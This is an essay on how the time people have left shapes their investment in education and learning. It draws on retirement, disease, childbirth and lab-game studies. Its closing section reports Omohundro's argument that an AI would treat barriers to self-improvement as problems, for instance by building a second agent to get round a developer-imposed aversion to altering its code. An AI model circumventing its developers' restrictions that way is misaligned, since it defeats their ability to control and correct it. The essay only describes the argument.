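If a longer career leads people to learn more, a shorter one should lead them to learn less. *Are Older Workers Willing to Learn?* (Ruhose, Thomsen and Weilage, 2020) reports what looks like the opposite. In 1996, Germany introduced a partial retirement scheme for workers aged 55 and over. Most participants chose to work full time for the first half of the contract and not at all for the second, receiving about 70 percent of their former net pay throughout. A typical man signed up at 59 and stopped working about three years later.

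Ruhose and colleagues studied enrolment at Germany's community learning centres, which offer cheap evening and daytime courses in almost every county. They had no records of individual retirees, so they compared 316 West German counties from 1995 to 2014. Most people who used the scheme were men, so counties with more men aged 55 to 64 should have had more early retirees. They tested whether the share of enrolments from people aged 50 to 64 rose in those counties.

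The 55-to-64 age group's share of enrolments in work-related courses rose by about 2 points, from an average of 21.5 percent, for each extra percentage point of men that age in a county's population. Most of these courses taught computing, and others covered subjects such as accounting and management. The timing also fits, since the effect appeared in 2001, when the first large groups of men were reaching the work-free half of their contracts, and faded after 2012, once the government had stopped subsidising new contracts. Enrolment in languages, health, arts and politics did not change significantly.

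Ruhose and colleagues concluded that older people are willing to learn demanding skills without a financial reason. The county figures leave some doubt. An age group's share of enrolments can rise because other people enrol less, and when the researchers measured enrolments against the county's population instead, the average effect was no longer statistically significant. Some men may also have hoped to earn money from a new job. Others may have been replacing computer training that their employer used to provide, so enrolment at the centres could rise even if the men were learning less overall.

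If the retirees did learn more, they may have enjoyed learning for its own sake, a benefit that retirement does not take away. Ruhose and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, in which some people value productive, mentally demanding activity and look for a substitute when they stop working. This would explain why participation rose more in computing courses than in yoga. It would also mean that the horizon effect applies only to learning that people do for later gains.

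However, computing is useful as well as enjoyable. In the early 2000s, a man of 62 who learned to use a computer could expect to use it at home for another 20 years. The horizon effect would still apply to him, but early retirement would not have shortened his horizon. We can't tell from enrolment figures whether people took courses because computing was useful or because they enjoyed it.

Retirees' time had also become less valuable. A typical course at the centres cost about €61 and took around 16 hours. If an hour is worth €20 to a man in full-time work and €5 once he has stopped, the full cost of the course, including his time, falls from €381 to €141. Suppose the skill is worth €200 to him at home and another €100 at work. While he is employed, he should turn the course down, because the €300 he would gain is less than the cost. After he retires he gains only €200, but that is more than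 the cost, so he should take it. He therefore learns more after retiring, even though he can no longer use the skill at work.

If free time were the only cause, enrolment should rise in every kind of course. The results for other subjects count against this explanation, but not decisively, because the margins of error allow for increases of 1 to 1.7 points in each. Free time combined with a specific need for computer skills would fit the figures about as well as a love of learning.

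The cheap-time explanation doesn't contradict the horizon effect, because it depends on a change in costs. Early retirement both shortens a career and lowers the cost of learning, so enrolment can rise or fall. The German women were a better test of the horizon effect because they were still in their jobs when they trained, and an hour of study cost them about as much as it cost women born a few months earlier.

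## What happens to education when lives get longer or shorter

Postponing retirement by a few years gives an 18-year-old little extra reason to study. To test whether the time people expect to have left affects their education, researchers need events that add or remove decades of life, or that change the risk of dying soon after leaving school, as diseases and medical advances can. But illness can also keep children out of school or make learning harder, regardless of how long they expect to live. The most useful cases are therefore diseases and dangers that strike in adulthood, after people have finished their education.

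### Learning early about Huntington disease

Huntington disease is an inherited brain disorder that gradually damages movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between ages 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of carrying the mutation, and since 1993 a genetic test has been able to show for certain whether they do. A carrier with no symptoms at 25 can expect to stay healthy until about 45 and live to about 60, compared with 79 for someone without the mutation.

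*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012) compared people who were born with this same risk and took the test before age 30. Of these, 114 carried the mutation and 36 did not. None of the carriers developed symptoms before 35. Thirty-six percent of the carriers completed a bachelor's degree, compared with 66 percent of the non-carriers. The gap was still about 30 percentage points after adjustment for age, sex, race and country.

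People who learn that they are free of the disease have less reason to join a study of it, so those who do join may be unusually well educated. If this explained the education gap between carriers and non-carriers, a similar gap should appear among people who took the test between 35 and 45, too late to affect most degrees. The gap in that group was only about 7 points and not statistically significant. The younger carriers and non-carriers had also been about equally likely to finish high school, before any of them took the test.

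The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The study had only 36 non-carriers, and based on the reported standard errors, the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 50 points. Some participants may also have taken the test after the usual age of graduation, when the result could no longer affect their degrees. If so, the effect on everyone else would have to be larger than 30 points.

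The gap in graduation rates is also surprisingly large given the money at stake. Oster and colleagues calculated that a bachelor's degree adds about $330,000 in present value to a non-carrier's lifetime earnings, and about $267,000 to those of a carrier whose symptoms start late. The carrier gains only a fifth less, yet carriers graduated little more than half as often. Part of the reason may be that carriers have fewer healthy years. At 20, a carrier who expects to stay healthy until 45 would spend about a sixth of her remaining healthy years on a four-year degree. If she values each of those years more because she has fewer of them, she gives up more by studying, in addition to gaining less from the degree.

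### Early symptoms and job training

Few people take the test, so Oster and colleagues also compared a larger group by the age their symptoms began. People whose symptoms began between 17 and 24 were 14 percentage points less likely to start college than those without symptoms by 30, and 33 points less likely to finish. Those whose symptoms began between 25 and 30 were just as likely to start but 14 points less likely to finish. This fits the horizon explanation, since most of the second group would have started college before they had any sign of the disease.

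Job training showed a similar pattern. People whose symptoms began in their twenties were 27 percentage points less likely to have trained for promotion or advancement than people who had no symptoms by age 40. They were no less likely to have done other training, such as courses their job required. But this comparison covers only 235 people, and only 14 percent of participants aged 35 to 60 had ever trained for advancement. The 27-point gap is larger than that share, so it depends heavily on the adjustment for age and other characteristics.

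About 10 percent of the people whose symptoms began earliest still completed a degree, although they had almost no healthy working life ahead of them. Oster and colleagues suggest that people may value some education for its own sake. Training for advancement fell to about zero in the group with the shortest horizon, as the model predicts for learning done only for later pay.

### Whether symptoms, distress or lower ability explain the gap

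Huntington disease eventually damages thinking, so people with early symptoms might leave college because they can no longer keep up. But participants' scores on two cognitive tests fell very little in the first few years after symptoms began, even as their movement became clearly worse. The people who took the genetic test are better evidence on this point, because the carriers among them had no symptoms at the ages when they would have been studying.

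Inborn differences in ability are also an unlikely explanation. Children inherit the mutation by chance, and comparisons within families found a gap of about 34 points in college completion, although these comparisons included fewer people and had a wide margin of error.

Distress is harder to rule out as an explanation. A student who learns that she will develop a fatal disease might drop out because she is upset, not because she would have fewer years to benefit from a degree. About half of the people with the disease reported some depression, the same share as among participants who had never been at risk. Depression rose sharply in the year people first noticed symptoms and returned to its earlier level by the next year. But a student who drops out during that first year may never go back, and these figures describe reactions to symptoms rather than to test results.

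Carriers also invested less in their long-term health. Among people who had ever smoked, 62.5 percent of those who tested positive still smoked, compared with 34.5 percent of those who tested negative. People whose symptoms began before the usual age for cancer screening were 15 percentage points less likely to have been screened. Difficulty with learning would not explain these differences, but distress might explain some of them.

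### How strongly education responds

In the working paper, a 10 percent increase in healthy life expectancy would make people about 4 percent more likely to complete college, an elasticity of about 0.40. This estimate comes from the comparison by age of symptoms. The estimate from the genetic tests is 0.89, and the elasticity for job training is 1.41.

*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013), the published version of the working paper, reports an elasticity of about 1.0 for college attendance. The working paper's lower figure is for college completion, so the two aren't directly comparable. The different outcomes may not fully explain why the published figure is higher, though, because in the working paper early symptoms reduced completion by more than they reduced entry.

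Even if individuals clearly respond to life expectancy, this may explain little of the difference in education between populations. Using the elasticity of about 0.40, Oster and colleagues calculated that longer lives account for only about 2 percent of the rise in American college completion between 1960 and 2010, and that differences in life expectancy account for about 10 percent of the differences in college enrolment between countries. Using the estimate from genetic tests instead would roughly double both shares. These calculations assume that ordinary students respond as people at risk of Huntington disease do.

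### Fewer deaths in childbirth in Sri Lanka

In 1946, about 1.8 mothers died for every 100 births in Sri Lanka. Women had five children on average, so a girl faced a lifetime risk of roughly 9 percent of dying in childbirth. By 1953, better access to hospitals and midwives, free ambulances, new drugs and malaria control had cut maternal deaths to 0.5 per 100 births.

Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, compared changes in girls' and boys' education across 19 districts, some of which had much larger falls in maternal deaths than others. Suppose literacy rose by 16 points among girls and 12 among boys in a district where childbirth became much safer, and by 13 and 11 in a district where little changed. Girls gained four points on boys in the first district and two in the second, so the estimated effect of safer childbirth is the extra two points.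 General improvements in schools or health do not affect the estimate if they helped girls and boys equally.

The fall in deaths added 1.5 years, or 4.1 percent, to the time a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65. It raised literacy among girls aged 5 to 19 by about one percentage point, or 2.5 percent, which was a third of the amount by which girls caught up with boys. Years of schooling rose by 0.17, or 4 percent, which is about 0.11 years of schooling for each added year of life. The elasticity with respect to life expectancy was 1.0 for years of schooling and 0.6 for literacy.

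The schooling figure is less certain than the literacy figure. It comes from a 1971 census in which 23 percent of people had no recorded level of education. A simple comparison found no effect, and the gain of 0.17 years appeared only after a statistical correction for the missing answers. School attendance figures from 1946 and 1953, which did not need this correction, implied a similar gain of 0.23 years, but that estimate was only marginally significant.

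Safer childbirth could also have helped girls by keeping their mothers alive. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney considered an extreme case in which no girl who lost her mother learned to read, while boys were unaffected. Even then, the fall in mothers' deaths would have raised girls' literacy by only 0.5 points, less than half the estimated effect. They also found no clear effect on women aged 25 to 44 in 1953, who were too old to return to school when childbirth became safer.

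Most of the girls in the study were under 12 or not yet born in 1946, so their parents probably made many of the decisions about school. Parents who considered only the years a daughter lived with them would have had little reason to respond to safer childbirth, because women married at 21 on average and most of the danger came after that. The results suggest that at least some parents also considered their daughters' adult lives.

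### HIV treatment in Malawi

In Malawi, free HIV treatment meant that both parents and children could expect to live longer. The government began offering it in 2004, and it reached clinics near the villages in a long-running survey shortly before the 2008 interviews. *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* (Baranov and Kohler, 2018) compares how households at different distances from these clinics changed between 2006 and 2010. Distance matters because patients need regular supplies of medicine and few people in the villages have cars.

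For a typical household, living about 6 kilometres closer to AIDS treatment raised children's schooling by 0.3 years. By 2010 it had also raised spending on education by about $2.50 per child every three months, or about 80 percent of the average over the period. Spending on children's clothes did not change and reported earnings did not rise, so these increases probably did not happen just because families had become richer. However, people near the clinics also worried less about AIDS, and better mental health may have helped them work and plan.

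Treatment could raise spending on school by keeping a parent alive and well enough to pay for it. Among people who had tested negative for HIV, the effect on education spending was about 30 percent smaller and no longer statistically significant. But the results were similar among households that reported no recent AIDS deaths and among those that reported no serious illness.

Baranov and Kohler describe a double horizon effect, in which HIV treatment lets both parent and child expect to live longer. A mother who expects to survive may be more confident that she can keep paying for school, or that she will live to benefit from her child's success. Treatment adds more years to women's lives than to men's, partly because women tend to catch HIV younger, so Baranov and Kohler compared daughters with sons to isolate the effect of the child's own life expectancy. Leaving out the children of HIV-positive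 respondents, they estimated that each added year of a child's life expectancy raises schooling by 0.1 years.

This is almost the same as the Sri Lankan figure, despite the different disease, country and period. Both estimates are valid only if nothing else about the health improvements favoured girls' schooling over boys'.

### Did longer lives cause the historical rise in schooling?

American men born in the mid-nineteenth century lived shorter lives than their great-grandsons and spent far fewer years at school. Many economists link the two changes through the horizon effect. Hazan disputed this link in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input* (2007), a draft of an article that *Econometrica* published in 2009. He argued that a longer life can raise schooling through the horizon effect only if people also work more over their lifetimes.

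In his model, people go to school only to earn more later, and there is no interest or depreciation. They choose the amount of schooling at which

1/θ′(s̄) = (T − s)(1 − l)

- T is the length of life and s is the time spent in school.
- l is the share of time given to leisure, so the right-hand side is the total amount of work after school.
- s̄ is the time actually spent studying, after subtracting leisure.
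- θ′(s̄) is the proportion by which a little more study raises the wage.

For someone who takes no leisure, another year of school costs a year's pay. To be worthwhile, that year must raise pay by at least 2.5 percent if 40 years of work will follow, or 2 percent if 50 years will. If each extra year of school raises pay by a smaller percentage than the last, people will therefore study longer only if they will also work more in total.

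Hazan found that, at age 20, men born in 1840 could expect to work more than 117,000 hours over their lives, compared with fewer than 90,000 for men born in 1920. More of the later group survived to old age, but they retired earlier, and the average working week had shrunk from about 60 hours in the mid-nineteenth century to about 40. Over roughly the same generations, the share of 17-year-olds who had graduated from high school rose from 2 percent to nearly 45 percent. Because lifetime work had fallen while schooling rose, he concluded that longer working lives could not explain any of the rise in schooling.

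Hazan's conclusion is consistent with the evidence from Sri Lanka and Malawi. He accepted that a longer life would raise schooling if working hours and retirement stayed the same, but claimed that the decline in work more than cancelled this effect in American history. His conclusion also applies only to schooling that people use to produce more at work. In Sri Lanka, women with more education tended to have better-educated husbands and fewer infant deaths, and those benefits do not depend on hours of paid work.

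Cervellati and Sunde (2013), in *Life Expectancy, Schooling, and Lifetime Labor Supply*, replied that more lifetime work is neither necessary nor sufficient for a longer life to raise schooling. They argued that the effect depends on the ages at which survival improves. People give up work for schooling when they are young and earn more as a result in middle age, so a better chance of surviving through the working years makes schooling more attractive.

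An example with two periods of life shows how this can happen. In the first, a young man either works or studies. In the second, if he is still alive, he works and earns 50 percent more if he studied. The table gives costs and gains in hours of pay at the unskilled wage.

| | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work given up by studying | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours worked later, if alive | 90,000 | 60,000 |
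| Chance of surviving | 60% | 85% |
| Expected later hours | 54,000 | 51,000 |
| Expected gain from studying | 27,000 | 25,500 |
| Better choice | Work | Study |
| Expected lifetime hours | 84,000 | 51,000 |

The later generation studies because its chance of survival is better, even though it expects to work fewer hours in the second period and over a lifetime. Shorter hours alone would not have changed the decision, because they reduce the pay given up and the pay gained by the same third. With a 60 percent chance of survival, the later generation would gain only 18,000 hours of pay from studying, less than the 20,000 it would give up. Lifetime work can also rise without encouraging study. If young men worked longer hours in the first period, they would do more work in total, but they would give up more pay by studying.

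The example assumes that students learn as much in school as before, even though the working week it replaces is shorter. In Hazan's model, people who take more leisure also study less during each year of school, so shorter hours reduce both what they learn and what they give up by not working. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether students' hours fell along with workers' hours.

Cervellati and Sunde found that the benefits of schooling relative to its costs had probably risen across generations of American men born between 1840 and 1930. In their calculations, a realistic improvement in survival could raise schooling while reducing lifetime working hours. Longer lives could therefore have contributed to the rise in schooling, but the calculations don't establish how much they did.

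Hansen and Lønstrup (2011), in *Life expectancy and income*, offer a different explanation, which assumes that students cannot borrow and older people cannot buy annuities (products that pay an income until death). People who are more likely to reach old age save more for it, so they have less to spend in middle age. Studying longer when young makes up for some of this loss by raising their pay in middle age. The larger savings also allow them to retire earlier. People can therefore study longer because they have more years of spending to pay for, even if they work fewer years.

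Even if these replies are right, longer lives probably contributed only modestly to the rise in schooling. Hansen and Lønstrup quote Hazan's figures, which show average schooling rising from 8.7 years for men born in 1850 to 15.5 for men born in 1960. Life expectancy at age 20 rose by about nine years between men born in 1840 and men born in 1940. If American men had responded as Sri Lankan girls did, nine more years of life would have added about one year of schooling.

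### The horizon people believe they have

People decide how much to invest based on the future they expect, even when that expectation is far from accurate. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that fewer than 10 percent of people at risk of Huntington disease take the genetic test before symptoms appear, although it is quick and inexpensive. Those who don't take it underestimate their risk and make decisions about work, saving and having children as if they did not have the disease, while people with a confirmed diagnosis behave quite differently.

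For a 25-year-old with a 50 percent risk, healthy life expectancy is about 62, halfway between the figures for carriers and non-carriers. If she plans as though she will be healthy until 79, her actual healthy life expectancy will be a poor predictor of how much she invests. Oster and colleagues suggest that people take comfort in believing they are healthy and accept some worse decisions in return. This would explain why many avoid a test that could help them plan.

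People in Malawi, by contrast, overestimated their risk of dying. On average, they put their chance of dying within five years at 39 percent, although the actual risk for people aged 35 to 40 was about 10 percent. Many had recently lost friends to AIDS, and half attended at least three funerals a month. Baranov and Kohler estimated that living about 6 kilometres closer to treatment raised the life expectancy implied by people's answers by about six years. This makes it more likely that schooling increased because expectations changed. But the survey had no question about how long parents expected their children to live, so the effect of the child's expected lifespan is still an inference.

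The Sri Lankan study had no data on how long families expected their daughters to live. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney assumed that families noticed the fall in deaths in childbirth, which is plausible because such deaths are easy to recognise and had been common. But families may have misjudged how much longer their daughters would live. If they expected three more years when the true gain was 1.5, schooling rose by only about 0.06 years for each extra year they expected, half the published estimate.

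## Experiments on learning when little time is left

Families in Sri Lanka and Malawi had to guess how long they or their children would live. In a laboratory, researchers can tell people exactly how many choices they have left and change that number at random from one game to the next. The same person then faces short and long horizons in one session, so age, ability, schooling and family duties can't explain why she behaves differently.

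The drawback of these experiments is that the investment is tiny. Participants need only a single choice to find out how well a gambling machine pays, and that knowledge is useless once the game ends. They don't have to practise anything, give up months of pay or risk failing a course. Such experiments can show whether people consider how often they will use something when deciding whether to learn it, but not how much this affects their decisions to acquire a skill.

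### What a piece of information is worth

Suppose one slot machine always gives 50 points. A second machine also gives a fixed number of points, but the player doesn't know what it is. There is a one-in-four chance that it is 80, and otherwise it is 20. The second machine gives 35 points on average, so trying it gives her an average of 15 fewer points than playing the first. If it gives 80, she can keep playing it and get 30 more points on every later choice. If it gives 20, she goes back to the first machine. Trying the second machine therefore gains her an average of 7.5 points for each choice that remains after the trial.

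| Choices left | Always play the known machine | Try the unknown machine first | Average gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 35 | −15 |
| 2 | 100 | 92.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 6 | 300 | 322.5 | 22.5 |

The payback point is three choices, one to try the machine and two to use the result. If she tries it at all, she should do so immediately, because each delay leaves her one fewer choice to benefit from it. The reasoning is the same as for the 5,000 course, except that discounting hardly matters in such a short game.

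### The Horizon Task

*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Horizon Task, a game based on this trade-off that researchers have since also given to language models. Thirty-one Princeton students aged 18 to 24 each played 320 games for course credit. Each game had two slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's payouts varied around an average that stayed fixed during the game, and the two averages differed by 4 to 30 points. The players could see on the screen whether they would have one free choice or six.

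The researchers fixed each player's first four choices in every game. In some games she played each machine twice, and in others she played one machine once and the other three times, so she knew less about the machine she had played once. In ordinary gambling games, people keep returning to the machine that has paid well and so learn most about it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of reward from the effect of information. The fixed choices remove this link between reward and information, but only until the player starts choosing for herself, so Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first free choice.

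They measured two ways of exploring. Directed exploration means choosing an option because less is known about it, in order to decide better later. Random exploration means choosing less consistently, so that a player sometimes tries the worse-looking machine by chance. Leaving out any preference for the left or right machine, their model gives the probability of choosing the lesser-known one as

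p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ΔR + A)/σ))

- ΔR is how many more points the lesser-known machine has paid on average than the other. It is negative if the machine has paid less.
- A is the information bonus, the number of points the player in effect adds to the lesser-known machine because she knows less about it.
- σ is decision noise, which measures how inconsistent her choices are.

If she has played both machines twice, there is no information bonus, so only noise could make her choose the machine that looks worse. She would choose a machine that looked 10 points worse about 12 percent of the time with σ at 5, and 27 percent of the time with σ at 10.

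Students explored more in the long games, where they had six choices, both by favoring the lesser-known machine and by choosing more randomly. In these games they picked the lesser-known machine half the time when it had paid 8 points less on average, which implies an information bonus of about 8 points. Of the 30 people in the analysis, 25 had a larger information bonus in the long games than in the short ones, and 28 had more decision noise.

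These students gave up more reward for information than it was worth. According to *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues, 2025), a perfect player would have an information bonus of zero with one choice left and 3 with six, and no decision noise in either case. But few people could work out the perfect strategy while playing. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that computing this strategy is infeasible in most problems of this kind, and that well-judged randomness can come close to it. The extra noise may be a low-effort substitute for calculation.

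The one-choice games also help with a problem in the German study of early retirees, who may have taken computer courses because they enjoyed them. A player who likes trying unfamiliar machines should try them however many choices she has. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, comparing her behaviour in long and short games removes this preference from the measure.

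### When the information is free

Players might explore more in long games for reasons unrelated to what they can learn. In *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, Nussenbaum and Daw (2024) tested this with 163 adults aged 18 to 30. In their child-friendly version of the game, players had one or four free choices between two apple trees and tried to pick the largest apples. In half the blocks, they also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree.

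Players chose the lesser-known tree more often in the long games even when they saw the apples from both trees. In that condition, they learned just as much about the lesser-known tree without choosing it, so they had no reason for directed exploration. The number of choices left should therefore have made no difference, but its effect was not significantly smaller than when players saw only the apple they picked (p = 0.07).

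Nussenbaum and Daw offer three explanations. Players may take more risks when they know they will have further chances. They may follow a rule of thumb, such as "explore when the game is long", without working out what the information is worth. Or they may learn less from an apple they only see than from one they pick, so picking it still teaches them something. The data give some support for the last explanation. In later choices, players on average gave apples they had only seen 77 percent as much weight as apples they had picked. Those who learned most from the free information also reduced their exploration most when they had it.

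If the rule of thumb is the main cause, people still respond to the horizon, but they may do so even when learning has no value. A larger response in long games therefore doesn't prove that people have weighed what they give up to get information against its later use.

### Whether the effect replicates

Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave the Horizon Task to 236 people and tested 175 of them again six weeks later. As a group, they sought more information in long games than in short ones in both sessions. Their choices were also more random in long games in the first session, though with a wide margin of error, but not in the second.

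The task is much worse at showing which people respond most to the horizon. Scores for directed exploration had a reliability of only 0.30 over the six weeks, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. This is partly because each score is the difference between two imprecise measurements. The low reliability makes correlations with other traits hard to interpret. For example, *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports a link between people's discount rates and directed exploration. The theory gives us reason to look for such a link, but it can't be due to impatience within a game, because each game ends too soon.

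The same participants also played a game with four machines whose payouts kept changing across 200 choices. They tended to avoid the machines they knew least about, so having many choices left evidently does not always make people curious. Information was less valuable in this game because it went out of date, but that would explain a weaker interest in information, not avoidance of it.

Money can't have been the main motive in some of these experiments. Wilson and colleagues' students played for course credit, and Phelps and colleagues paid $20 an hour regardless of performance. People responded to the horizon even when they had only points to gain, which suggests that the response comes easily. We can't tell from these experiments whether people would respond more or less strongly if a mistake cost them a year's pay.

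### Older adults with the same number of choices

The Horizon Task gives people of all ages the same number of choices, so the number of choices left cannot explain any difference between age groups.

In *Differential Impacts of Healthy Cognitive Aging on Directed and Random Exploration*, Mizell, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 51 people aged 65 to 74 with 32 aged 18 to 25. Phelps and colleagues later expanded the sample to 157 older and 141 younger adults. The larger study includes people from the first, so it isn't an independent replication.

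Both age groups had a clearly larger information bonus when they had six choices, so older adults still took account of the horizon. But their bonus was lower than that of younger adults in both short and long games. Life expectancy has no bearing on a game that ends after six choices, so a rational response to the time left can't explain this gap. Older adults might have carried over a habit from daily life, where they have fewer years to use what they learn. They might also dislike uncertainty more, or find exploring more tiring.

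Part of the gap came from a minority. Mizell and colleagues found that about 26 percent of the older adults sought almost no information, even when the lesser-known machine was clearly the better choice. These people did worse at the task, while the other older adults did about as well as the young.

Older adults also increased the randomness of their choices less than younger adults did in the long games. Phelps and colleagues used response times to investigate why. In their model, a person gathers evidence about the two machines until it reaches a threshold, then chooses. A high threshold makes the person slower but less likely to choose the worse-looking machine by accident. Older adults had a higher threshold in both kinds of game and, unlike younger adults, didn't lower it when they had six choices. They may do less random exploration because they are careful to avoid mistakes.

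Despite their caution, older adults chose the machine that was truly better 76 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for younger adults. On the first free choice, younger adults were less accurate in long games than in short ones, but they caught up with the older group by the third. Their early errors seem to have come from exploring, but exploring did not give them better results overall in this task.

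The older participants were not typical of their age. They had spent about three more years in education than the younger group, and the researchers had excluded 40 of 201 older volunteers for low scores on a test of cognitive impairment. The difference between older and younger people in general might therefore be larger. Researchers can randomly assign the number of choices but not a person's age, so the comparison between age groups has the same weaknesses as a survey.

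### Great tits and other foragers

Animals face a similar problem when they look for food. Suppose a bird has two feeding places, one that gives food on 40 percent of hops and one on 20 percent, but doesn't know which is better. It tries both equally often and then stays with the one that has given more food. After five hops at each, it picks the better place about 75 percent of the time, and after ten hops at each, about 84 percent. In a session of 20 hops, sampling five times at each place brings 6.5 rewards on average, while sampling ten times at each uses up the whole session and brings 6. In a session of 200 hops, the longer sampling brings more, about 72 rewards instead of 70.

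In an experiment published in *Nature* in 1978, Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor tested whether great tits sample in this way. Kacelnik's doctoral thesis, *Studies of foraging behaviour and time budgeting in Great Tits (Parus major)* (1979), describes work on the same problem and a separate experiment on the time horizon. The birds came close to the best balance between sampling and feeding for a session of limited length. Their response to the time horizon also fitted maximising total food over a period better than always choosing the place more likely to give food on the next hop.

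These results make it less likely that the human findings depend on instructions or on students guessing what the researchers wanted. The great tits weren't necessarily calculating, since natural selection or experience could have given them a rule that usually works. Kacelnik also simulated several simple rules for choosing between the two places and compared them with the behaviour of real birds.

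*Diet choices of blue jays as a function of time spent foraging* describes jays that fed in bouts of 10 or 20 minutes. They attacked the less profitable type of prey more often at the start of a bout, probably to sample it, and again in the last minute. Sampling can't explain the late increase, because the jays had almost no time left to use what they learned. More likely, they attacked poor prey because passing it up is worthwhile only if better prey will arrive before the bout ends. A researcher who only counted choices of the worse option would mistake the late increase for exploration.

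Rats that played a version of the Horizon Task in a maze-like arena also sought information, but unlike people, they explored less when the horizon was longer. Animals therefore do not always invest more when they have longer to benefit.

### Socioemotional selectivity theory

The psychologist Laura Carstensen has proposed that a short time horizon changes people's goals as well as their investments. *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* (Chu and Carstensen, 2022) describes her theory that people who see little time ahead care less about learning and exploring, and more about what is emotionally meaningful. They might choose an evening with an old friend over a party full of strangers. The theory concerns how much time people think they have, so it should apply to a young person with a serious illness as well as to an 80-year-old.

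A direct test would change how much time people think they have left without changing their age. A researcher could ask a student to imagine moving abroad alone in a few weeks, or ask a retired person to imagine a medical advance that adds 20 healthy years. If the theory is right, the student should become more interested in close friends and the retired person more interested in new people. But the imagined move also involves a parting, which could make people want to see their friends regardless of how much time they thought they had. Varying the number of choices in a gambling game is a cleaner test because it changes little else.

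Many studies instead use a questionnaire that asks people how much time and opportunity they see ahead of them. *Future Time Perspective in the Work Context*, a systematic review, found that workers who see more of both are more motivated to grow and develop. It also found support for the idea that this motivation declines with age because the future seems shorter. Results were less consistent for social and emotional motives, which the studies measured by people's concern for guiding the next generation. These are associations, so other differences between workers could explain them. For example, poor health could make the future look short and leave people with less energy to learn.

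Evidence on emotions is weaker still. According to the theory, older adults generally have better emotional well-being because they focus on emotional goals, so people who see less time ahead should feel better. Chu and Carstensen acknowledge that several studies don't find this, and that in some, seeing less time ahead predicts poorer well-being. Several also don't find that people who see less time ahead pay more attention to positive information. Bae, Jeon and Walker (2022), in *Future Time Perspective, Priority of Social Goals, and Friend Networks*, note that many studies of age and the theory's main ideas give inconsistent results.

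### Lower returns or different wants

In Ben-Porath's model, a person's tastes stay the same and only the return on learning falls. In Carstensen's theory, the person's tastes seem to change. The two may differ less than they appear to, because *Future Time Perspective in Occupational Teams* explains the shift in goals by when each kind of goal brings its benefits. Time with someone close is rewarding in itself, while the benefits of gathering knowledge or contacts come later.

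Suppose an evening with an old friend is worth 10 to a woman in enjoyment. An evening with strangers is worth 4 in enjoyment, plus 1 a month from new contacts for as long as she can use them. If she has a year left in her city, the strangers are the better choice, at 16 against 10, but if she has three months left, the friend is better, at 10 against 7. She values friendship and contacts exactly as before, even though her choice makes it look as if her preferences have changed. Consistent with this reading, Liao and Carstensen (2020), in *Age-Related Social Selection and Its Associated Emotional and Cognitive Costs Across Adulthood*, describe older adults as "relieved from the burden to prepare" for a long future.

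The two explanations make different predictions about knowledge that is useful straight away. Older people should want it as much as anyone if only the returns have fallen, but less if they have become less interested in knowledge itself. Shavit and Carstensen (2020), in *Age Associated With Preference for More and Emotionally Meaningful Information*, asked 262 people aged 18 to 93 to imagine an invitation to one of four activities. Before deciding, they could look up how emotionally meaningful each activity would be and how it would benefit them in future. Older people wanted more information than younger people and preferred the emotionally meaningful kind, whereas earlier studies had found that older people look up less information when making decisions.

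This result fits lower returns to learning better than it fits a general loss of curiosity. Someone with little time left has good reason to learn how best to spend it, and she benefits as soon as the activity begins. However, the choice was hypothetical. The preference for emotional information could also reflect either lower returns or a change in tastes, since future benefits are worth less to an older person even if her tastes stay the same.

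Results from the Horizon Task suggest that both returns and tastes matter. Players adjust how much information they seek from one game to the next, which is too fast for a lasting change in what they want. Older adults made this adjustment too, as the theory of returns predicts. But they were less interested in information than young adults even when both had the same number of choices. This is harder to explain by returns, and could reflect a change in tastes that builds up over decades. If so, giving older people more time would restore some of their reason to learn but might not fully restore their desire to.

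## Time horizons in theories of AI self-improvement

In a gambling game, researchers can set how many choices a player has left, but not what she wants. Theorists who write about AI agents can specify both the agent's objective and its time horizon, then work out whether the agent would improve itself. The best-known arguments for self-improvement leave the time horizon mostly implicit.

### Lasting gains in Omohundro and Bostrom

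In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that AI systems would want to improve themselves because the gains would last. A system that made its algorithms more efficient, or learned to learn faster, would have "better performance forever". He expected such systems to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. For example, if developers gave a system an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second agent to do the improved thinking.

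The argument depends on the agent being able to use that lasting performance. An agent with one task left benefits from a faster algorithm only once, however long the algorithm would last. Permanence also makes mistakes worse. Omohundro warned that a modification might subtly change a system's goals, causing it to act badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. He therefore expected systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. An agent with a short horizon gains less from a good change, but it also has less reason to check for a bad one.

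He listed three cases in which a system might not preserve its goals, such as when storing them takes up too much space, but he gave no exceptions to self-improvement. He came closest when he wrote that a system would have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities if doing so did not use too many resources.

Bostrom was less sure that an AI would repair flaws in its own reasoning. An agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but the flaw does little harm if nobody offers those bets, and leaving it alone saves mental effort. Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how often the flaw will matter, which may not be often even over a long life.

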